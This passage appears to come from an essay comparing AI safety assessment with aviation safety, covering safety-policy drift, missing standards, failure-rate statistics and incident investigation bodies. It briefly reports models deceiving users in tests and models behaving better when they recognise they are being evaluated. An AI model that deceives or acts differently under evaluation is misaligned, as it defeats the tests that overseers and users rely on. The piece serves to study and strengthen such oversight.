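Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how drift can happen but not how often it ends in disaster. They acknowledge this limit, and also that developers who revise their safety policies may simply be learning. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose checking whether the revisions follow new safety evidence or moves by competitors. Until someone does this, their paper is a good list of warning signs but does not establish that AI companies are drifting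 towards an accident.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aviation assessors work with agreed standards. Boeing and the FAA could disagree about how severe an MCAS failure was, but both knew that a catastrophic failure had to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI assessor who finds that a model deceives its users in one test in 200 has no comparable figure. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist even for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions, called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe its work. AEF-1 would help readers compare assessments, but it does not define an acceptable result.

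Airlines also have decades of reliable crash counts, because nobody overlooks the crash of an airliner. JATR's chairman gave a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. AI developers may have far more activity to count, since an agent can complete millions of tasks in days, but they do not notice every failure. If an agent completes three million tasks with no serious failure detected, and the company's monitors catch every failure, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious failures is below one in a million. If the monitors catch only one failure in ten, the company can be equally confident only that the rate is below one in 100,000.

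The count is also much less useful once the developer replaces the model. Later versions of the 737 kept many of the same systems for decades, but a new AI model may behave differently from its predecessor in ways nobody predicted. Barkett and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers treat earlier safe releases as precedent, rather than as proof that the next release is safe.

Tests are less trustworthy for AI systems than for aircraft parts such as angle-of-attack sensors, which don't behave better when an inspector is present. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior, so a model may do well partly because it recognizes that it is being tested. Assessors can compare test results with records of ordinary use, but only if the developer provides those records.

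After a crash, investigators such as KNKT and the NTSB have legal authority, flight recorders and established methods. They can also disagree publicly, as the dispute over the Ethiopian report showed. By contrast, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident worked at OpenAI's invitation. Barkett and colleagues propose an AI body modelled on the NTSB, together with anonymous incident reporting of the kind pilots already use. Both could start before anyone agrees on how safe an AI system must be, because investigators can find out what happened without such a standard.

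Standards would still be worth having, but the FAA's standards did not stop it from certifying the MAX. JATR warned that regulations cannot anticipate every way complex systems interact, so following all of them does not ensure safety. It wanted designers to remove hazards where they could and rely less on pilots to correct them. An assessor of an AI agent should likewise ask whether the company could remove a dangerous permission before asking how well someone will supervise its use.
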